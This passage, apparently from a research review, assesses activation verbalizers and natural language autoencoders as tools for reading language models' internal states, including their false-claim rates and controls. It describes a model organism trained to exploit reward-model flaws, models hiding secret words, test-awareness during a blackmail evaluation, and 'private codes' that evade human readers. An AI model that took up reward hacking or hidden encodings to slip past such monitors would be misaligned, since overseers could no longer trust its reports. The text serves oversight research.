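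In another experiment, the researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question and asked the explaining model whether the answer would change without it. The trained Qwen3-8B was right in 83% of cases, Llama in 58% and the untrained Qwen3-8B in 9%. The explaining model's answers are behaviour claims. In this task it works from the text of the question and receives no activation, so strictly speaking it isn't acting as a verbalizer.

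The last task trains the model to describe which inputs activate a feature. Its labels are less reliable, because other models wrote them by looking for a common theme in the texts that most activate each feature. The trained model's descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels it had learned from, which Li, Guo and colleagues attribute to errors in the labels. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train on the same kind of labels and warn that agreement with them does not establish that a description is correct. A feature description is about texts in general, and it becomes one of the five kinds of claim only when someone applies it to a particular prompt.

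### The activation as its own answer key

All of these methods need labels, and researchers can only make labels for things they already know how to find out. A natural language autoencoder needs no labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a second model, the *reconstructor*, to turn the explanation back into the activation. The explanation counts as good if the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method.

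The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after layer $\ell$, the layer the activation came from. Its input is a fixed prompt that contains the explanation and introduces it as the summary of a text. To get the reconstruction, the researchers multiply the reconstructor's activation at the last token of that prompt by a learned matrix and add a learned vector.

Before any of this, they scale every activation to length 1. With $h$ for an activation, $z$ for an explanation, AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, the loss is the average squared distance between original and reconstruction:

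$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

They report it as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$, regardless of the explanation. An FVE of 0.7 therefore means that the reconstructor's error is 30% of that baseline. FVE averages over many activations and compares each one with the vector that the reconstructor produces from its explanation, so the sentences in an explanation affect the score only through that vector.

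**Warm start.** The verbalizer and reconstructor begin as copies of the target model, which can't yet do either job. The researchers cut off texts at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

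**Reinforcement learning.** This stage no longer uses the summaries. The verbalizer writes explanations of new activations, and each explanation gets a higher reward the smaller its reconstruction error. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to rebuild the activations from the verbalizer's current explanations. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The NLAs in the paper reach a final FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

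**The KL penalty.** The loss does not require readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their FVE went up, so the researchers added the warm start. During reinforcement learning, they also subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty compares the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start, which keeps its writing close to the style of the summaries.

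The explanations seem to be in ordinary language, not a private code between the two models. The FVE fell only a little when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French.

### Where the mental vocabulary comes from

An NLA's text has to match another text only during the warm start. Claude writes that other text, following instructions to guess which features a language model would use to predict what comes next, with a focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the passage breaks off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt deliberately "leads the witness", because they want the verbalizer to start out close to its eventual task.

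Claude is given only the text, not the target model's activations. In the published example, a passage on Korean history stops in the middle of a name, at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude writes in its summary that this "requires completion of the dynasty name". This is a reasonable observation about the text, but it is phrased as a claim about what a reader needs. The verbalizer learns to produce such sentences from activations, and the KL penalty then discourages it from moving away from them. Its explanations can therefore describe expectations and thoughts that no one has checked for in the target model.

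The researchers counted one NLA explanation, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", as showing awareness of a test (GPQA is a set of hard science questions). The word "thinking" may reflect something about Opus 4.6 or only the point of view that the warm start taught. Šekrst and Geld add that the verbalizer is itself a finished chat model, so it inherits whatever vocabulary the target model had acquired for describing itself.

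Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They try to limit these biases by using mainly web-like text for the warm start, because it has no assistant whose thoughts Claude could speculate about. They did not study the effect closely.

### Picking out a state without describing its role

An explanation scores well only if the reconstructor can recover the right vector from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that this rewards text that identifies a state, even if the text is wrong about what the state does.

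An explanation might list words that a state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then claim that the model has decided to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the vector. If so, deleting the claim about purpose would not affect the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector. An intervention on the state would distinguish the three versions, because only the original predicts what the model would then do.

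Šekrst and Geld find support in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted single claims about the input text from explanations and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims did the most damage, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that if the score measured truth, false claims would fare equally badly whether or not they were on topic. The order is what one would expect if the score measured closeness. Both trends were noisy, though, and every deleted claim was about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about a state's role.

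The imagined explanation ignores the fact that explanations have limited space. A milder version of the experiment with implausible starting summaries ended every warm-start summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every explanation, but stopped within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, presumably because explanations had a length limit and a sentence that never varies does not help identify a vector. So a clause about a state's role that survives training probably does help identify the vector. But it could help only as a label. "Softening bad news" might distinguish apologetic passages very well even if the model makes no decision to soften anything.

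The main experiment shows how far an NLA's score can diverge from the truth of its statements. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote the usual summaries for the first, but for the second they told Claude to identify the important features of the text and then write something related to them but false. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged both NLAs' statements about 1,000 new texts.

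| | Usual summaries | Implausible summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's summaries, before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap in reconstruction between the two NLAs. The gap in plausibility also narrowed, but mainly because the ordinary NLA got worse. The other NLA's statements remained almost entirely implausible. This result goes further than Šekrst and Geld's argument, which assumes that the part of an explanation that identifies the state is accurate. In this case, the activations could be reconstructed nearly as well even though almost all of the explanations' plain statements about the text were false.

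The researchers guess at two ways this could happen. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly. That may be enough, since an NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67. The falsehoods may also have followed regular patterns that let the reconstructor infer the topic. In either case, the explanation contains information the reconstructor can use, but it would misinform a person reading it.

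This test used one small model and a fifth of the usual training texts, and even the ordinary NLA was much less accurate about the text than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had the lower FVE, at 0.61, so the comparison doesn't support using FVE as a measure of accuracy.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that seems to count against this. They trained NLAs for three Claude models and tested them at intervals on five tasks where they knew in advance what an activation should contain. Results improved on all five as the FVE rose, although some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

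A more striking case is a model organism built on Claude Haiku 3.5 and trained to exploit known flaws in the reward model that scores its answers. As NLA training progressed, explanations of its activations mentioned reward models and their biases more often, even for unrelated prompts. The NLA's training texts did not include the documents from which the model organism had learned about these flaws. But the NLA had started as a copy of the model organism, so some of that knowledge may have come from the verbalizer's own weights.

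These results are compatible with Šekrst and Geld's argument. They show that explanations become more informative to a reader as training proceeds, as they would if they identified states more precisely. Over the same period, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined. A rising FVE is a reason to expect more information in the explanations, but little reason to believe a particular sentence, especially one about what a state is for. Šekrst and Geld show that the score can't confirm such sentences, not that the sentences are false.

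### Claims that someone asked for

A question to an oracle determines what kind of claim the oracle makes. If the question is about the assistant's goal, the answer will be an intention claim, even if the activation contains nothing about goals. When Karvonen and colleagues asked about a user's gender, they told their oracle to answer only "Male" or "Female", so it couldn't answer that the activation didn't show the user's gender.

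A question can even be worded to request the wrong kind of claim. The guessing-game models were asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The text did not contain the word, so the right answer was false as a claim about the prompt. The answer was useful because it revealed something about the target model's training.

In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, small changes in wording moved oracles' scores by as much as 10% in either direction. Some answers also elaborated on what the question supplied. When they asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle answered that users choose the string "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, although nothing in the exchange had to do with memorable names.

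An NLA receives the same general request for every activation, so nobody chooses the kind of claim in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this makes its statements stronger evidence. When the explanations for an English prompt kept referring to Russian, no question had suggested it. An oracle asked whether the user was Russian might have guessed yes, and an auditor would have had no reason to ask.

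This argument works well for the topics of an explanation but less well for the kinds of claim it makes. Nobody had suggested Russian as a topic, but the warm-start instructions included describing a text, predicting its continuation and saying what a model must be thinking. The mixture of claims in an NLA's explanation partly reflects those instructions. The reader also has to sort the claims by kind, whereas with an oracle the question determines the kind.

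If either method doesn't mention a topic, that is only weak evidence that the topic is absent from the activation. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's explanations of tokens right next to those remarks did not mention the suspicion. With an oracle, a user can at least ask directly about a missing topic, though the answer may be a guess.

### The methods compared

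In the table, "checked in training" means that training compared claims of this kind with an answer key, even if a narrow one. "Produced but unchecked" covers claims a method makes either unprompted or in response to a question. The last row leaves out feature descriptions, which are not about a particular run of the model.

| Method | Prompt | Belief | Computation | Behaviour | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
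| Untrained patching (Patchscopes, SelfIE) | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked |
| LatentQA decoder | Checked in training | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked |
| Activation oracle | Checked in training | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked |
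| Predictive concept decoder | Produced but unchecked | Checked in training (attributes of the user) | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked |
| Natural language autoencoder | Checked in training (warm start only, against Claude's summaries) | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked | Produced but unchecked |
| Model trained on intervention results | Not produced | Not produced | Checked in training (effect of swapping an activation) | Checked in training (effect of removing a hint) | Not produced |

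## Checking claims about the prompt

Prompt claims are the only kind that a reader can settle without running the target model again or altering it, because the transcript is the answer key. To check one, the reader compares it with the text up to the activation's position and gives it one of three marks:

- **Supported:** the text states or entails the claim.
- **Related but false:** the text doesn't support the claim, although it fits the subject.
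- **Unrelated:** the claim has no connection to the text, like the white jacket in the explanation of the carrot couplet.

"False" has a broad meaning here. An explanation's claim that the text mentions a certain king is false if the text doesn't mention him, even if nothing in the text rules him out.

An ordinary language model can check thousands of claims this way, and a person can audit the results. The other four kinds of claim require at least new runs of the target model, and often an intervention or a model organism. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes truths about the input, truths about the hidden state, and truths about the whole process, such as what the model plans. Only truths about the input can be checked without access to information inside the model.

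A reader who has the prompt learns nothing new about it from a supported claim, but the claim is some evidence that the activation contained the information, provided the verbalizer couldn't have guessed it. Checking the claim also contributes to an estimate of the verbalizer's error rate, which helps the reader decide how literally to take its other statements about prompts.

Marking a claim false shows only that it is false as a claim about the prompt. For example, "The user is a Russian speaker" fails the check but stays on the list as a claim about what the model believes.

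### Themes, entities and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on text resembling pretraining data. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the verifiable claims from each explanation, judge them against the text and sort them by specificity. Some claims describe a theme ("content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records"), some name an entity (a historical figure called Jungjong), and some give a detail, such as an alleged quotation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the theme claims were true, compared with 28% of the entity claims and 24% of the detail claims.

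Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records falsely claimed that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The Sillok are the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, so one would expect such a passage to cite them. Readers will probably miss errors like this unless they check the text.

Haiku 4.5 sometimes miscategorised claims, so the small gap between entities and details may mean little. The gap between themes and the rest is much larger, but themes have an advantage that has nothing to do with reading activations: a vague claim is true of more texts. *On the Monitorability* suggests measuring the informativeness of a claim $c$ as

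$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations of which the claim is true. "The model is processing text" is true of all of them and scores 0. An accuracy figure means little without some idea of how informative the claims were, since a verbalizer could reach 100% by writing only empty ones.

Claims about details may also be wrong more often because the activation doesn't contain the details in a usable form. Dingeto fitted linear probes to single activations of Qwen2.5-7B. After correction for chance, the probes recovered the gist of the text about 18% of the time and specific facts about 6% of the time. When the activation lacks usable details, a verbalizer that has learned to write specific sentences must get them from somewhere else.

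### Recurrence across tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. For each claim in the final token's explanation, they counted how often it appeared in the explanations of the earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, and in their audits they give more weight to claims that appear at several positions.

This rule is sensible but has limits. Themes are easier both to get right and to repeat, so part of the effect may come from specificity. A correct claim about the last token can't recur, because the last token is different at each position. The check also takes many tokens, about 5,000 for ten explanations of about 500 each.

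Recurrence may also be better evidence about the activations than about the text. In five transcripts where Opus 4.6 switched languages, the explanations repeatedly named the language it would switch to well before it did so, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The early mentions of Russian were false at every position as claims about the prompt. A recurring claim that is false of the text should be checked again as a claim of another kind.

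### Using the reconstructor as a fact-checker

An NLA's reconstructor offers a possible automatic check on its claims. If a claim reflects the activation, removing it from the explanation should make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but single results were so noisy that they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims.

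Dingeto replaced claims instead of deleting them. For an explanation $z$ and a version $z_{\neg c}$ in which only the claim $c$ has been changed to a false alternative, the test measures the drop in a normalised reconstruction score $\tilde r$:

$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as *grounded* if the drop exceeds a threshold. Of 1,517 specific claims by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, about 2% were grounded, and the loosest threshold raised this only to 4.2%. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The same explanations still scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the explanation's gist.

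*On the Monitorability* reaches a similar result with a different method. Its author, Denamganaï, used a reconstructor to compare an activation's own explanation with alternatives. When the alternatives were explanations of activations from other conversations, the correct explanation won all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim falsified, the original won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment also treats the NLA's own explanation as true. Since such explanations contain many false claims, some of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another.

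The reconstructor can therefore be used to detect an explanation that belongs to the wrong text, but it is unreliable for checking a name or a date. Its errors could also be systematic. In Dingeto's experiments on synthetic texts, whose content was known exactly, every standard training run produced *private codes*, false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Most of that dependence disappeared with a separately trained reconstructor, so the wording was a convention between the model that wrote the explanations and its original reconstructor. Denamganaï looked for such conventions in a released NLA and didn't find them. Having another model reword the explanations worsened reconstruction by only 2.1% as much as substituting another activation's explanation did.

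### Do false claims increase during training?

Three groups have tracked false claims through reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards reconstruction, and their results seem to conflict.

| Study | Target models | How the judge scored claims | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude models | Verifiable claims, true or false of the text | False-claim rate roughly flat |
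| *How robust are natural language autoencoders* | Qwen2.5-7B | From 0 to 1 with partial credit; nonsense scores 0 | Plausible claims fall from 21% to 7.6% |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Supported, contradicted or unsupported; forecasts left out | False claims become more common |

Lek and colleagues report that false claims rise with reconstruction quality, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. These correlations overstate the problem because they use an index that averages false claims with writing defects, each measured relative to its starting level. The false-claim share and the proportion of text that false claims occupy rose by at most 11 points, from an already high level. Writing defects roughly doubled, so they account for most of the rise in the index. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined.

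The steep fall reported in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* may have a related cause. The paper's judge gave nonsensical claims a score of zero, so an NLA that wrote less coherently would have scored lower even if it made no more mistakes about the text.

A change in the mix of claims could also raise the overall error rate. With the Opus 4.6 figures, an explanation whose claims are half themes and half details would be 44% accurate. If training moved the mix to one quarter themes and three quarters details, accuracy would fall to 34%, even if each kind of claim stayed as reliable as before. Lek and colleagues found that explanations did become more specific to their texts during training. A judge answered questions using either the right explanation or that of a closely related text, and the gap between its results in the two cases grew.

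The target models also differ, and that alone may explain the different results. On the present evidence, false claims become somewhat more common when researchers train NLAs on small open models and stay about level on Claude models. None of the three groups found that reconstruction training reduces false claims, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion result had given some reason to expect a reduction.

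### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues tried to fix the reward itself. In a standard NLA, the reconstructor has to commit to one vector. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit an explanation $z$, and all vectors have length 1, the lowest expected error it can reach is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

Information in the explanation therefore has no effect on the reward if it leaves the average unchanged. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but the average is zero before and after, so the best possible error stays at 2.

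*Flow-NLA* replaces the single guess with a denoising task. The reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and predicts the noise that was added. The explanation "left or right" now helps because it rules out candidates that the noisy vector alone does not. The verbalizer's reward increases with how much its explanation improves the prediction across a range of noise levels.

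| Target model | NLA | False claims | Writing defects per explanation | Behaviour prediction (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released by Anthropic | 92.6% | 2.45 | 82.7 |
| | Standard, retrained | 83.7% | 1.63 | 74.9 |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released by Anthropic | 83.1% | 1.78 | 83.4 |
| | Standard, retrained | 77.8% | 1.38 | 82.4 |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 84.8 |
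| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard, retrained | 81.3% | 1.50 | 73.6 |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 69.6 |

The last column gives a score for how well a judge who saw only the explanation could predict whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

Flow-NLA makes fewer false claims than the standard NLA on all three models, and most of its other scores stay close to the standard NLA's. But well over half of its claims are still false, and its reward, like the standard NLA's, doesn't check claims against the text. Lek and colleagues say that it may still reward unsupported wording. They also switched to scoring explanations with a running average of the reconstructor instead of its latest version, so it isn't certain that the richer reward caused the improvement.

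### Rewarding factual claims directly

After 500 iterations of reinforcement learning, Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more with an accuracy score added to the reward. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation from 1 to 9, based on the transcript and four sampled continuations. This score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Claims about the transcript became substantially more accurate, and results on most other evaluations did not get meaningfully worse.

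They chose the brief schedule because penalising false claims throughout training had taught the NLA to be vague. For example, one of their texts was an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the NLA supervised throughout training wrote "likely university setting", which is correct but gives little information. Even the brief schedule raised a judge's vagueness rating from 3.2 to 3.6.

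Factuality training also reduced *steering sensitivity*, which measures how often an NLA mentions a concept that the researchers have injected into the activations. The reward may have caused this directly, because an injected concept is in the activation but not in the text. An NLA that reports it as part of the text makes a false prompt claim, which the judge penalises. If so, the training discourages NLAs from reporting information found only in the activations, which is what makes activations worth reading. The evidence is mixed, though, because the secret words of the guessing-game models are also absent from the prompts, and the NLAs did not become meaningfully worse at naming them.

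### Recovering the text itself

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer only to recover the source text, a task called text inversion. A separate model then answers questions from the recovered text alone. After ordinary training, they sample eight reconstructions per activation and score them on gist, detail, and matching names and numbers. They then train the verbalizer to favor the higher-scoring reconstructions over the lower-scoring ones.

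With a small Qwen model reading activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct answers rose from 39% to 62%. The best earlier method tested reached 49%. The comparison did not include NLAs, and the texts were at most 64 tokens long.

They also tested a version built on Llama itself on one-sentence clinical summaries, which it had not been trained on. The three verbalizers trained to answer questions invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for the text inverter, which mostly left names out and got 3% of them right. Preference training didn't cause this improvement, since the inverter's rate was 6% before it. The training also lowered the inverter's accuracy on the patient's age from 49% to 27% and on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the score of a model given no information, and it made the output more repetitive.

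### Changing the target model

Dingeto concludes that training should change the target model instead of the verbalizer. His method, *RECAP*, adds small linear predictors to the target model during its training. These predictors must read chosen facts from a hidden layer, such as which of 64 words occurred recently, so the model learns to keep those facts readable. On Pythia-160M, a very small open model, a newly trained verbalizer named words that were in the text 44% to 46% of the time with RECAP, compared with 6% without it. A separate probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time, up from 82%.

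For 64 words, any worsening of the model's ordinary predictions was too small to distinguish from zero, but for 512 words it was clearly measurable. The facts also become unreadable again within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. Words that were not chosen in advance show no improvement.

For claims about the prompt, RECAP mostly duplicates the transcript. It would be more valuable for facts that aren't in the transcript, but its predictors need correct answers to train on, and those are hard to get for beliefs and intentions. RECAP also shows only that the activation stores a fact, not that the fact affects the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activations at the layer in question, the model's behaviour barely changed.

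### From the prompt to the model's cognition

If one of these methods produced a verbalizer whose claims about the prompt were 90% accurate, its claims about beliefs and plans might still be less accurate. We could expect similar accuracy if both kinds of claim came from the same process and went wrong for the same reasons, but there are good grounds to doubt that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't make this inference and limit their results to claims about the input text.

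Every claim a perfect text inverter made about the prompt would be true, but the inverter would report nothing about what the target model believed or intended. A second model asked about those beliefs would be guessing from the recovered text. A verbalizer that relies partly on text inversion can likewise be accurate about the prompt while guessing about everything else.

Factuality training weakens the inference further. Bazzani and Mossing instruct the judge neither to reward nor to penalize claims about the model's inner state. The training therefore raises accuracy on prompt claims without correcting claims about cognition, and the higher accuracy is no evidence about claims about cognition. None of their changes to the NLA, including factuality training, improved results on an evaluation that tests whether a misleading hint changed the model's answer.

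Lek and colleagues' results allow a rough test, at least for behaviour. If accuracy about the prompt carried over to behaviour, NLAs with fewer false claims should be better at predicting what the target model does. For Qwen2.5-7B, the released NLA has the most false claims but the best predictions, while Flow-NLA has the fewest false claims but the worst predictions. The order is also reversed for Apertus, and there is little relationship for Gemma. The test used only 248 conversations, so small differences may be noise, but there is no sign that NLAs with fewer false claims predict behaviour better.

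It is also unsafe to infer from false claims about the prompt that an explanation's claims about cognition are worthless. *On the Monitorability* describes claims about the transcript as the easiest case. They are certainly the easiest to label, but they may not be the easiest to read from an activation. For example, the model may no longer represent a date from forty tokens ago in a readable form, but it could still prominently represent what it is about to write. An NLA could then misstate the date but correctly describe what the model plans to write.

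To carry reliability from one kind of claim to the other, researchers would have to show that the two vary together. That would take:

1. a set of explanations containing claims about cognition with known answers, from model organisms or interventions
2. prompt claims from the same explanations, matched for specificity so that vague ones don't inflate the score
3. evidence that explanations with more accurate prompt claims are also more accurate about cognition, beyond what a reader could guess from the transcript
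4. a new comparison after any further training on factuality, since such training can change one kind of accuracy and not the other.

The guessing-game models would be a good place to start, because explanations of their activations contain ordinary claims about the prompt and sometimes the secret word. A judge could mark the prompt claims to see whether explanations with fewer errors name the word more often. A positive result would apply only to facts planted in the model by training. Making the same comparison for claims about intentions would require model organisms with planted goals.

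## Finding out whether a claim came from the activations at all

A sentence in an explanation can be true of the target model even if it didn't come from the model's activations. Suppose a user asks a Chinese model what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and a verbalizer writes that the model is withholding facts about the event. That may well be correct, but anyone who knows the topic and where the model was made could have guessed it.

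Li and colleagues call information *privileged* if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. A verbalizer can write correct sentences without privileged information, either by drawing on its own knowledge or by *text inversion*, which means recovering the input text from the activations and answering from it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* concludes from this that a reader of activations can do better than a reader of the transcript only on claims that the transcript leaves open. Even a perfect score on a test of claims that the transcript settles is therefore no evidence of privileged information.

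### Five controls

Each of the following controls removes one possible source of an answer or holds it constant.

| Control | Procedure | Rival source it rules out | What could still explain a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only reader | Give a model the transcript and the same question, without activations | The visible text, as far as this reader understands it | Clues in the text that a better reader would have used |
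| Text recovery | Rebuild the text from the activations, then answer from the rebuilt text alone | Text inversion | The verbalizer's own knowledge, or better recovery than the rebuilding model managed |
| Verbalizer without activation | Ask the verbalizer the same question with nothing inserted | The verbalizer's own knowledge and hints in the question | Text inversion |
| Identical tokens | Compare activations from the same words in two runs where the model's state should differ | The nearby text and the verbalizer's own knowledge | Earlier text that differs between the runs |
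| Planted knowledge | Train a fact into the target model only | The text and the verbalizer's own knowledge | Lucky guesses |

The text-only reader and the verbalizer without activation each need only one extra run, so it makes sense to start with them. If a verbalizer scores no better than a control, its score is no evidence that it used the activation, though it may have.

A verbalizer could pass the identical-token control by recovering earlier text from the activations. Attention copies that text into later positions, so the activations at two identical phrases can differ just because the text before them differed. The strictest version of the control keeps the entire text the same and changes the target model's weights.

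### When the transcript already holds the answer

Li and colleagues began with a benchmark that earlier papers had used to support both Patchscopes and the LatentQA decoder. Each item combines a snippet of text with a question about something the snippet mentions. One snippet refers to the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the question asks for the official currency. The items cover six relations, including athletes and their sports, products and their makers, and stars and their constellations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within its first 20 tokens.

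The text-only reader was an unmodified copy of the target model. It received the snippet and the question, while the verbalizers received activations and the question.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only reader | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

On average, access to the activations gave the finetuned decoder no advantage on Llama and left it slightly behind on Ministral. Results on Llama varied by task. The decoder was significantly better at naming athletes' sports (84% against 76%) and positions (66% against 59%), and significantly worse at naming the countries that foods come from (45% against 58%). Its advantage on athletes may partly reflect answer style, since the 20-token limit lowers the score of a chat model that doesn't answer right away. The Patchscopes figure is also unstable. It rose to 0.49 when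 Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation one item at a time instead of in parallel.

A reader with no activations scored as well as the decoder, so the benchmark can't show that the decoder read Llama's knowledge of currencies and athletes. The decoder may still have used that knowledge.

### Rebuilding the text first

The text-only reader may have had an unfair advantage, because it saw the snippet and the decoder did not. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the snippet can be recovered from the activations. They trained an inversion model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from activations, applied it to the benchmark, and gave the rebuilt text to a model that received no activations.

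Given the activations of every token, the inversion model recovered the snippets almost word for word. It scored 95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap on which 100 is a perfect match. Answers based on the recovered text averaged 0.64 over the six relations, the same as the decoder's. Text inversion is therefore enough to explain the decoder's score.

With a single activation, recovery was much worse. The better of two inversion models reached a BLEU score of 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the structure and the year but names the wrong stadium. Even so, a model answering questions from such text was right about 31% of the time. Patchscopes reached 38%, but it had 32 attempts at each question. The researchers inserted the activation into each of the verbalizer's 32 layers and counted the question as correct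 if any output contained the answer. With one attempt, using activations from the same layer as the inversion model, Patchscopes averaged under 10%.

A verbalizer that receives many activations is therefore more prone to text inversion than one that receives a single vector. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on 12 consecutive positions, and its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text, compared with 2.8 for their ordinary NLA. They also trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The 12-position NLA reached about 0.8, so copying nearby text could account for much of that score.

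### People who exist only in the target model

Li and colleagues wanted questions that could not be answered from the text, so they invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained the target model on 500 short biographies and interviews per person. The verbalizers, which had no such training, received activations from the sentence "My name is", followed by a name, and had to supply that person's attributes.

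The researchers built three versions of this dataset, called PersonaQA:

- In **PersonaQA**, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In **PersonaQA-Shuffled**, the same attributes are dealt out at random. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In **PersonaQA-Fantasy**, everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes a sport called Zephyrball.

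Averaged over the six attributes, the results for Llama were as follows.

| Method | PersonaQA | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only reader | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentQA decoder | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |

The decoder scores twice as high as the text-only reader on the first dataset, but the shuffled dataset shows that it got most of those answers by recovering the person's name and guessing the country from it. When Li and colleagues gave the decoder activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answer matched the country the model had learned in 3% of cases and the country suggested by the person's name in 94%. Without this test, the decoder's higher score would suggest that it reads privileged information.

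Patchscopes seems to do better on the shuffled data, with 24% on sports and 27% on board games. As a check, Li and colleagues prompted Llama 32 times per question without any activations, again accepting any correct output. That gave 19% on both attributes, so most of Patchscopes' apparent success came from the number of attempts.

The zeros on the invented people are harder to interpret. The target model correctly completed between 50% and 92% of sentences about these people, depending on the attribute, but this shows only that the facts were in its weights. Processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't particularly require the model to retrieve his favourite sport, and if it hasn't, the activation doesn't contain that fact for a verbalizer to read.

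Karvonen and colleagues got better results with their activation oracles on their own version of PersonaQA-Shuffled, which has 100 people. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, which had not yet learned about these people. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five people, so always giving the same answer would usually score about as low as a model without oracle training. The shuffling also makes the name useless as a clue. The 14% is therefore modest evidence that the oracles read something the models had learned.

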